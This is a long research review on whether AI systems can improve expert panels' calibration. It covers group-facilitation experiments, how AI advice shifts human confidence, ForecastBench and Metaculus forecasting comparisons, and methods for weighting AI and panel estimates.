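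The facilitator's arguing may not explain why Córdova and colleagues succeeded, because they also used a newer model, smaller groups, and messages that responded to the conversation instead of following a timetable. Perhaps most important, their group members started with different favourites, and one of the three already preferred the right candidate. Groups without help succeeded at almost the same rate in the two experiments (31% and 33%), so the city task was not obviously harder. Improving on that rate may still have been harder in the city task, because when a group shares a mistaken favourite, nobody in it wants to argue for the right answer. Giving such groups an arguing facilitator would better test a challenger for overconfident panels.

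The city groups show signs of overconfidence. Their members generally thought they had performed well, although only about a quarter of the groups had chosen the best city. In 254 of the 281 groups, everyone reported the same decision, so members had little disagreement to make them question it. The AI facilitator did not change how successful people felt. Like the ratings in the RiskComp experiment, these answers cannot be converted into probabilities, but they suggest that sharing more facts does not by itself make a group doubt a wrong conclusion.

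### When the only dissenter is junior

On many panels, someone already disagrees but has good reasons to keep quiet. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, created this situation with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups of four. In each group, three people played senior employees and one played a junior. The seniors were to decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone eventually received the same pay. The groups chose a team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one.

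Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which the AI paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about the private channel, so they could not tell whether an objection came from the junior or the AI. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) described this system earlier.

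The AI's counterarguments left the juniors more satisfied with both the process and the outcome, and made them feel less marginalised. One junior said that the AI made the atmosphere more fluid, and also that it made them see the seniors' point of view again. It is not clear that a challenger should have this second effect on a group's only dissenter.

When the AI passed on the junior's messages, juniors typed an average of 709 characters, compared with 578 without AI. This increase was not significant after Lee and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, and juniors did not send more messages. Their psychological safety, the feeling that they could disagree without being punished or embarrassed, fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale. They also felt less influential and less supported by their teammates.

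The interviews suggest why. Seniors often ignored the AI, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This didn't harm the junior when the AI had generated the counterargument automatically, but when the AI was rewording the junior's own argument, the junior saw the group dismiss it and could not defend it without revealing who had written it. Some juniors also found it tiring to follow the discussion while writing to the AI, and had to wait for its next turn before their point appeared.

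The seniors' reaction was partly reasonable. They knew that the AI, like the physician the chair asks to object, would disagree whatever they said, so its objections alone were no evidence against their choice. The junior's disagreement could have been evidence, but the system hid it among automatic objections to protect the junior's identity, which removed the seniors' main reason to take it seriously. Labelling such a message as coming from an unnamed member might keep more of its value, although in a group with one junior the seniors would probably guess who sent it.

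Neither kind of AI seems to have given the junior much influence over the result. About 80% of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors preferred. The tasks had no correct answers, so this does not show that the decisions were bad, and the experiment could not have measured calibration. It does show that a group can enjoy, or at least tolerate, a challenge and still choose what its seniors prefer.

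The more encouraging half of these results has less evidence behind it than the number of publications suggests. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that AI counterarguments raised satisfaction in 12 groups without significantly changing psychological safety. The juniors' safety scores with the AI have the same average and spread as those for the counterargument groups in the 2026 paper, so these are probably the same groups and not a replication. If so, the juniors in the other 12 groups began with an average safety score of about 4.8, and their fall to 3.17 was steeper than the combined figures suggest. Each result is based on only 12 juniors.

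### Objections to one person's plan

An AI may be harder to ignore for someone who works alone and has to revise a plan. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes an experiment in which 45 design students, working alone, redesigned a city's website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students simply reflected on their work. Another 15 followed written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people the website would affect. The remaining 15 received eight objections from an AI, each from the viewpoint of someone such as an elderly resident or a city employee.

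Students who received the AI's objections edited an average of 1.93 ideas, compared with 0.53 among those who only reflected. But students with written instructions edited 1.60, which was not significantly different from the AI group. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from asking students to consider other people's objections, which doesn't require an AI. The AI's objections were more specific, however, and students could respond to them directly. One student had planned a chatbot that would answer every question. After the AI objected that some elderly people might not use computers or smartphones, the student had the chatbot pass conversations on to the city's call centre.

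The students could also tell the AI which ideas to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 did. Some protected their plans to use chatbots or AI because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks. Experts on a panel could use the same option to protect their most confident claims, which are the ones a calibration challenger most needs to examine.

Several students said they felt more confident because the AI had tested their ideas. This may not be a general effect, since students' average confidence in their ability to do such work did not differ reliably between the three groups. The objections also came from a language model rather than from residents or city staff, so surviving them is little evidence of whether the website would work.

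### Adding a measure of confidence

Researchers could test calibration in most of these experiments by asking members, before and after the discussion, how likely it is that their group's choice is correct. A group that makes a single decision would supply only one outcome, so researchers would have to pool answers from many groups. The hiring and city tasks would suit this well because they have correct answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) already reports Brier scores for individual judges, which improved after an AI debate and worsened after one-sided AI advice. The table shows what the experiments in this section measured instead.

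| Study | Participants | AI's role | Main outcome | Calibration measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 350 people in 120 groups of two or three | Devil's advocate against the majority or an algorithm | Small gain in accuracy from the interactive advocate against the algorithm; no reliable gain from opposing the majority | No, but members rated their performance |
| Córdova and colleagues | 414 people in 138 groups of three | Summaries, nudges and counterarguments | Correct consensus rose from 32.6% to 56.5% | No |
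| Alsobay and colleagues | 1,475 people in 281 groups, including human facilitators | Encouraging contributions and tracking pros and cons, without arguing | More facts shared; no reliable change in decisions | No, but members rated their success |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 48 people in 12 groups of four | Counterarguments | Higher satisfaction; no significant change in psychological safety | No |
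| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 96 people in 24 groups of four | Counterarguments, with or without the junior's private messages | Juniors more satisfied with counterarguments alone; less psychological safety when the AI passed on their dissent | No |
| *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* | 45 design students working alone | Objections from the viewpoints of people affected | More edits than after reflection, but not reliably more than with written instructions | No, but students rated confidence in their abilities |

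## Does AI advice bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy?

Unlike the group experiments, several experiments have asked people how sure they were before and after an AI advised them. Nearly all tested individuals. AI advice changed people's confidence fairly easily, but did not reliably bring it closer to their accuracy. In two of the experiments, people's confidence moved towards the level the AI displayed, which helped only when that level happened to match their own accuracy.

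### Executives and Nvidia's share price

A 2025 experiment on about 300 managers and executives compared those who consulted ChatGPT with those who consulted their peers, and the results were discouraging (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025, *Research*, Harvard Business Review). According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each executive looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned the executives either to talk in small groups or to ask ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone forecast again.

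The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of about $5.11, and the executives who talked with peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' forecasts had improved. The researchers treated forecasts with decimals, such as $132.47 instead of $130, as a sign of overconfidence. These became more common among the ChatGPT users and less common in the peer groups.

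The accuracy result is weaker evidence than the sample of 300 participants suggests, because all the forecasts concerned one share over one month, so the executives' errors must have had much the same cause. Forecasts improved when people lowered them and got worse when people raised them, which suggests that the price ended up below what most of the executives expected. If Nvidia had risen sharply instead, the same conversations would have left the ChatGPT users with more accurate forecasts than the peer groups.

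Decimals are also a poor measure of confidence. ChatGPT often answers with exact figures, and someone who copies $132.47 may still believe the price could easily be $20 higher or lower. A group that agrees on a forecast through discussion will probably settle on a round number, however sure its members are. If decimals did measure confidence, the result would conflict with Silver's finding that discussion usually raises confidence. It would have been better to ask each executive for a range they were 90% sure contained the price, and to repeat this for many shares.

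Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise, and that its detailed answers may have impressed the executives too much. They also suggest that people who talked to colleagues may have moderated their forecasts to avoid looking naive. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. It also had no group that reconsidered their forecasts alone, and none that used ChatGPT and then talked to colleagues, although the researchers recommend that combination. Their version of ChatGPT had no access to live market data, which current assistants can look up.

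### Better forecasts from an overconfident assistant

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the executives' results. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people forecast six quantities in November 2023, including the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. Everyone had a chatbot to consult:

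- Some participants used GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, for example by starting from the record of similar past events.
- Others used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect that record.
- The control group used an older, weaker model that had instructions not to forecast at all.

People with the superforecasting assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the overconfident assistant made errors 28% smaller. This is surprising because the overconfident assistant did worse on all six questions when the researchers asked both assistants for direct forecasts. Its forecast of sea arrivals was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the other assistant.

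Part of this is due to one strange question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many people may have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. Users of the overconfident assistant gave far higher figures, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the data, but the overconfident assistant reduced error with or without the question.

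These results don't show whether the participants' confidence was justified. Participants answered the main questions with a single number and were scored on its distance from the truth. Someone can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. Suppose a forecaster is estimating how many people will arrive by sea, and the true figure is 25,000. Before using the assistant, she guesses 60,000 and is 90% sure that the figure lies between 20,000 and 100,000. Afterwards, she guesses 30,000 and is 90% sure that it lies between 28,000 and 32,000. Her error has fallen from 35,000 to 5,000, but her new range, unlike the old one, doesn't contain the answer. If she did this on every question, her score on Schoenegger's measure would improve greatly while her calibration became much worse.

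The two experiments probably had different results because of what the participants already knew. The executives could see Nvidia's price, so ChatGPT could add little except an opinion about the trend. Few people know even roughly how many commercial flights operate worldwide in a day, so even a biased assistant can help by supplying a figure of about the right size. Experts forecasting in their own field are more like the executives in this respect. The control groups also differed. Schoenegger and colleagues gave every group a chatbot, so they could not show that either assistant was better than no AI.

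### Confidence drifts towards the AI's

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence directly. They asked 270 people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and to say how sure they were, from 51% to 100%. Participants judged 40 profiles alone, 40 with an AI and then another 40 alone. On the profiles participants judged with it, the AI was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was very well calibrated overall.

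Participants always gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's, so changes in their confidence were not reactions to the AI's assessment of that profile. Their average confidence still moved closer to the AI's 80% while they worked with it, and it stayed closer after the AI was removed, although the effect weakened. Their accuracy without the AI did not change and averaged about 64%. Someone whose confidence settled at 80% under these conditions would be overconfident by 16 percentage points as a result of working with a well-calibrated AI.

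Participants' confidence drifted toward the AI's by a similar amount, with no reliable difference, whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or made it alone. But among participants who were told after each answer whether they were right, confidence in the final stage was no longer reliably closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Expert panels often wait months or years for that feedback, so they may be less protected against the drift. However, every participant worked with the AI, so practice alone could explain some of the change.

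### Learning caution from a cautious display

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* avoids that problem by comparing three versions of the same AI. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 300 novices, who judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. It worked as follows:

1. Participants studied 40 labelled examples.
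2. They gave the probability that each of 100 new cells was a blast, and saw the correct answer after each one.
3. They judged another 100 cells, but now saw an AI's prediction after each one instead of the correct answer. They knew that the AI was about 94% accurate.
4. They judged further cells with no AI and no feedback. A better Brier score gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

The researchers compared calibration in steps 2 and 4. The three groups of 100 differed only in how the AI's predictions looked in step 3. The calibration error in the table is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so 0 means perfect calibration.

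| Display in step 3 | Display's own calibration error | Participants' error before | Participants' error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities, too cautious for such an accurate AI | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities, mostly below 10% or above 90% | 0.005 | 0.062 | Essentially unchanged |
| Labels only, "blast" or "non-blast" | Not applicable | 0.067 | Essentially unchanged |

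Only the cautious display improved people's later calibration. The AI was cautious because its developers had trained it on human probability judgments, so it learned to be about as uncertain as people are, even though it was right far more often. Near-certainty matched the AI's accuracy, but the novices were right only about 70% of the time, so the right level of confidence for them was closer to what the cautious display showed.

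The improvement was useful but incomplete. The average curve that the researchers fitted to these participants' answers implies that when they said 90%, the true chance was about two thirds at first and about 77% in the final test. They had learned only to be less certain in general, and their ability to tell blasts from other cells improved no more than it did in the other two groups. After the researchers statistically corrected each person's overall level of confidence, the remaining differences between answers had become only slightly more informative, and no more so than among people who had seen only labels. The cautious display therefore worked like the flat cut in the 20-claim panel, which still helps novices who are overconfident about nearly everything.

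The drift that Li and colleagues found explains both results fairly well. People seem to adopt the confidence of an AI they work with, whether or not their own accuracy justifies it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports that the drift in Li's experiment worsened calibration for most participants, who were already overconfident. Overconfident people may learn nothing from the example of a calibration challenger that is very accurate and reports its confidence honestly, but one that understates its confidence misinforms them, even though their calibration may improve. The paper rejects understating confidence covertly and recommends keeping the AI's real probability available and disclosing any altered one. However, people might not copy an AI's caution if they knew it was exaggerated.

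Other research also suggests that calibrating the AI is not enough. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experiments on AI advice. In one, people tended to perform better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed than when it was accurate. In the other, showing the AI's confidence helped, but it did not matter whether that confidence was well calibrated.

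One explanation is that people have information the AI lacks. Suppose an AI gives each of 200 patients an 80% chance of infection, and it is well calibrated, so 160 of them have one. A physician who has examined the patients is sure that 100 of them have an infection and doubtful about the other 100. In the first group 95 have one, and in the second 65 do, so the AI's 80% is too low for the first group and too high for the second. To be useful to this physician, the AI would have to be calibrated separately for the cases where she is sure and the cases where she is not. That requires her to state her confidence as well as her diagnosis.

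### When an AI contradicts a confident person

A challenger can also lower confidence by disagreeing. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked them to estimate the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then labelled each photograph "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", without a confidence level, and participants could revise their estimates. The AI was correct about 76% of the time. Participants were correct 62% of the time before its advice and 66% afterwards.

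People who were nearly certain changed their estimates most when the AI disagreed. Those who gave a probability of at least 90% and then saw "Under 21" lowered their estimates from an average of 97.6% to 77.6%. People with estimates near 50% moved only about 8 points when the AI contradicted them. When the AI agreed with an estimate of at least 90%, the average change was less than one point. Individual reactions probably varied widely around these averages, because participants left their estimates unchanged 79% of the time.

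A calculation shows how unusual this pattern is. The AI answered "Under 21" for 70% of the people who were under 21 and 17.5% of those who were over 21, so that answer was four times as likely for someone under 21. An estimate of 97.6% is odds of about 41 to 1. Dividing by four gives about 10 to 1, or 91%, so the participants moved further than the evidence required if their first estimate was sound. It probably wasn't, given how often they were wrong. By the same rule, someone at 55% should have fallen to about 23%, so people near the middle moved much too little. (This assumes that the AI's errors had nothing to do with the participants' own.)

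This is encouraging for a calibration challenger, since overconfidence does the most damage when confidence is extreme. However, the pattern was the same whether the AI was right or wrong. People apparently could not tell good objections from bad ones, perhaps because the AI gave no reasons.

An expert panel may benefit from an AI's objections without judging whether each one is sound, if the AI is right often enough. Suppose a panel gives 90% to each of 100 claims, and 70 are true. An AI that is right 76% of the time, with errors unrelated to the panel's, will contradict about 23 of the 30 false claims and 17 of the 70 true ones. If the panel lowers all 40 of those claims to 70% and leaves the others at 90%, its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.19. Lowering every claim to 70% would improve it only to 0.21. The benefit of following the AI shrinks if it tends to make the same mistakes as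 the panel.

### When several AIs agree or disagree

An organisation could also consult several AIs and show their disagreements. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. They rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after the advice. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations. Three AIs made people more accurate than one did on the income and dating tasks, but five AIs did not.

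Unanimous AIs raised people's confidence on every task. When one of three AIs disagreed with the others, confidence fell. Whether this helped calibration depends on whether confidence fell mainly on wrong answers. Tsuchiya and Baba do not report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, but they report when people changed their minds. The table gives the results for panels of three AIs.

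| Task and panel | Change in confidence | Wrong at first, switched to a correct majority | Right at first, resisted a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | +0.51 | 90% | 21% |
| Income, one dissenter | −0.21 | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | +0.40 | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending, one dissenter | −0.23 | 31% | 75% |
| Dating, unanimous | +0.40 | 59% | 32% |
| Dating, one dissenter | −0.22 | 37% | 65% |

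With one AI dissenting, people were much better at keeping a right answer, but they were also much worse at giving up a wrong one. This makes sense, because there were only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with the majority had the dissenting AI on their side, whether they were right or wrong. The drop in confidence therefore probably fell on right and wrong answers alike within these cases. (The figures for resisting a wrong majority vary a lot between participants.)

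Confidence may still have dropped in the right cases. When all five AIs in the larger panels agreed, they were highly accurate. Being surer of those predictions than of the ones on which the AIs split would therefore improve resolution, even if people could not tell which of their disputed answers were wrong. But a confidence rating from 0 to 6 can't show whether they adjusted by the right amount.

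In panels of five AIs, a single dissenting AI did not reliably change people's confidence on any task. Confidence fell only when the AIs split three to two, and then only on the income and reoffending tasks. A lone AI challenger may also fail to reliably change confidence on a large panel of like-minded experts.

Agreement among AIs can also mislead. Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent advisers. If an organisation asks one language model the same question five times, a unanimous answer should be weaker evidence still.

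### From individuals to groups

A group will probably react less to an AI's disagreement than an individual would. If pairs discounted an AI as heavily as they discounted outside estimates in Minson and Mueller's experiment, the 20-point fall among Kovach's most confident participants would shrink to about 12 points.

The drift in confidence might be stronger in a group, because people also copy one another's confidence. Li and colleagues review experiments in which people who made decisions together came to express similar levels of confidence, regardless of differences in their accuracy. In one experiment, the similarity lasted after they stopped working together. An AI that sounds very sure could therefore raise the confidence of members who never consult it, through colleagues who do. A cautious AI might spread caution in the same way, though these experiments tested neither possibility.

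Members who use the same assistant may also start to make the same mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues checked for this by taking the median forecast in each condition, which normally cancels out many individual errors. Without the hash-rate question, the overconfident assistant reduced the average individual's error from 0.67 to 0.47 on their standardised scale, but it raised the error of the median forecast from 0.15 to 0.28. The superforecasting assistant reduced both, to 0.40 and 0.11. Including the hash-rate question reverses the result for the overconfident assistant's median, so six questions are too few to establish whether that assistant makes the median worse. But if five experts each consult the same assistant before a meeting, it may push their errors in the same direction, like those of the physicians who read the same X-ray.

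## Is the AI well enough calibrated to correct experts?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on short-term questions about public events. This makes them credible challengers on those questions, but AI models can still be badly overconfident on other tasks. How far a panel at 90% should move when an AI gives 60% depends both on the AI's record and on whether its forecast reflects information the panel has not already taken into account.

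### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting. AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so they can't have learned the answers in training. Each round has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, all with yes-or-no answers. Market questions, for example whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket. Software generates the dataset questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

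Forecasters answer different sets of questions, so an ordinary Brier score would reward whoever got the easy ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) describes a correction that subtracts each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. On a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score. Suppose the market gives an event an 80% chance, a forecaster gives it 90%, and it happens. The market's score is 0.04 and the forecaster's is 0.01, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.03. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty.

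The institute then adds back the average difficulty and converts the result to a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

### Parity with superforecasters, and the objections

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also qualified. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Earlier that year, the institute's trend line had projected parity for May 2027, according to its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*.

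"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the others, so gaps of this size could easily arise by chance between equally good forecasters. The gaps could also be real but too small for the data to confirm.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days. The superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024, so the comparison set 2026 systems against a two-year-old human score on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on teamwork and updating. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, which the company published in April 2026, adds that they faced many questions under severe time pressure, and that developers can now tune their systems to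 the dataset questions because the sources are public.

These are fair objections to the claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. They matter less for a calibration challenger, which needs to improve on a particular panel's judgment, not an elite forecasting team's.

The objection that the AI may be copying forecasts it has seen matters more. Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see a market price for each market question. The institute had reported that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. A system can score well by repeating a good price, without contributing any judgment. A challenger that sees the panel's estimate of 90% and answers 88% may also be copying, so a panel should collect the AI's estimate before revealing its own.

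In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether forecasters on the benchmark add anything to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and each beat the market significantly without the correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

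The figure of 442 is a little harsh, because it is based on comparing forecasts with the market price on their due date, while the price in the prompt was ten days older. Someone who copied the older price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. About three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard scored no higher, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The institute's own simple test models scored a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

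The institute told Dominus that systems on the main leaderboard have tools for finding current information, so the price on the due date is the right standard. It had already disclosed most of the problems. In July it warned that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also publishes a separate leaderboard for models that receive no market prices. Dominus accepts that the institute made these disclosures and objects mainly to how other people cite the scores. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if the design stays the same.

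### A live comparison

A tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the two main problems, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions in the same season and the AI systems cannot see the people's forecasts. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, which also partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about teamwork.

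The score for each question is 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability), using the probabilities each gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20.03, so it typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The average was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, a difference of about 0.3% that is far from statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

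ForecastBench's old baseline therefore probably didn't create the appearance of parity. But both tests measure overall accuracy, so a system can score well while being consistently too cautious or too bold.

### Correcting forecasts after the fact

Developers can fix a consistent bias with arithmetic. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that works as follows:

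1. Ten copies of an AI agent separately search the news and estimate the probability of an event.
2. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to resolve them. Its revised estimate replaces the average of the ten only if it has high confidence in the revision.
3. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

Averaging helps because single runs are erratic and the Brier score penalizes large errors heavily. If three runs assign probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens, their average penalty is about 0.12, but the penalty for their average forecast is 0.09. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. Asking a model to pick the best of the ten forecasts did worse than averaging them.

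The last step corrects for hedging. Alur and colleagues found that language models give too many estimates near 50%, perhaps because of how developers train them to please human raters. Changing the prompt helped little. The correction, called Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant, here √3 (about 1.73). It raises a forecast of 60% to 67% and one of 85% to 95%. It lowers forecasts below 50% in the same way, and it makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse.

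The complete system scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions were old, so the searches could have leaked some answers, but Alur and colleagues estimate that only 1.65% of search results did and that this barely affected the scores. Rescaling also improved the human forecasts, but the AI stayed slightly ahead even when the researchers chose the best possible constant for the superforecasters.

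### Biases that rescaling may miss

The correction assumes that the AI is too cautious, but on share prices it may be too confident. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen cases and asked for a forecast and an 80% range for the next month. The ranges contained the actual return about 69% of the time. The middle 80% of past returns would have contained it 78% of the time, so the model was less well calibrated than a simple rule using the same data. Its forecasts were also too optimistic, averaging 2.0% against an actual average of 1.1%.

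In a separate test with 1,283 sets of ten shares, GPT-4o expected recent trends to continue, although the returns tended to reverse. This supports the suspicion that ChatGPT misled the executives in the Nvidia experiment by extrapolating. The most effective change to the prompt reduced this extrapolation by only about 30%. GPT-4o is an old model, so current models' errors may differ in size.

More recent results on sport are better. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in football forecasts averaged over seven model versions, though averaging might hide opposite biases in individual models. It also found that the models' most likely result was right 73% of the time when their stated confidence was relatively high and 50% when it was low, so the confidence ratings were at least informative.

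### How far should the panel move?

Suppose a panel is 90% sure of a claim and the AI gives it 60%. One way to combine the estimates is log-odds pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds:

log-odds(combined) = (1 − w) × log-odds(panel) + w × log-odds(AI)

Here w is the weight on the AI, equivalent to the weight of advice on a log-odds scale. The panel's odds are 9 and the AI's are 1.5. Equal weights give combined odds of √(9 × 1.5), or about 3.7, a probability of 79%. A weight of 0.3 on the AI gives odds of about 5.3, or 84%. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would give 75% and 81%. Pooling log-odds stays closer to the panel because it treats a confident estimate as a claim to have strong evidence.

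Averaging makes sense if the panel and the AI have interpreted the same evidence differently. If the AI instead started from even odds and reached 60% using entirely separate evidence, its estimate would mildly support the panel. Multiplying the odds, as the rule for independent opinions requires, would then give 13.5 to 1, or 93%. The panel therefore needs to know what the AI's 60% is based on to tell whether to become less or more confident.

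That calculation also uses the panel's 90% without adjusting it for the panel's past record. If the panel first lowers its estimate to 70% because of that record, averaging that with the AI's 60% gives 65%. The panel's record accounts for 20 points of the change and the AI for only 5.

Past forecasts can also help set the weight. Alur and colleagues looked for the mix of AI forecast and market price that would have produced the lowest Brier score. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the AI scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but the best mix gave the AI a weight of 0.33 and scored 0.106. A less accurate adviser can therefore improve a better forecaster's estimate. On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the best weight for the same AI was 0.87, with a wide margin of error. The right weight depends on whom the AI is advising and about what, so a panel can't just take a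 figure from a leaderboard.

### Shared sources and shared errors

An AI that has read the same papers as the panel will tend to make some of the same mistakes. If both rely on a flawed study that makes infection look too likely, moving toward the AI's estimate won't remove that error, and it will add any other errors the AI makes.

Suppose that neither side is biased overall, and let σP and σA be the typical sizes of the panel's and the AI's errors in log-odds. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the best weight on the AI is:

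w = (σP² − ρσPσA) / (σP² + σA² − 2ρσPσA)

The table shows what happens when the AI's typical error is 1.5 times the panel's.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the AI | Panel's 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 90% |

At a correlation of two thirds, the panel should ignore the AI's number, though not necessarily its arguments. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight stays at one half whatever the correlation, but the benefit shrinks. Averaging halves the expected squared error when the errors are independent and reduces it by only a tenth when their correlation is 0.8. (If the AI is the more accurate of the two, shared errors raise its weight, because the panel then has less to add.)

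Consulting more AIs doesn't necessarily solve this. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's forecasts of the American stock market had a correlation of 0.74 with those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that all three models extrapolated in similar ways. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four AI agents all got the same eight matches wrong, each time by backing the favourite. This need not be a flaw, since backing favourites is usually sensible, but the agents' picks were hardly independent. The quality of the AIs matters too. In the Metaculus summer season, the median forecast of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the median forecast of the best ten.

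### A good record in another field

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly by forecasting geopolitics. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better. A superforecaster who challenged those experts would have pushed their forecasts in the wrong direction.

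AI forecasters have made the same mistake as human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI had done so by November. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Expert panels face many such questions because they often have to predict what will happen if someone takes their advice. An AI's overall score also doesn't show whether it becomes less confident on questions that divide experts.

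In a recent mathematics study, a frontier model greatly overestimated what it could solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed those that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Platt scaling with the AIA Forecaster's constant would have made the model more overconfident, raising an estimate of 62% to about 70%.

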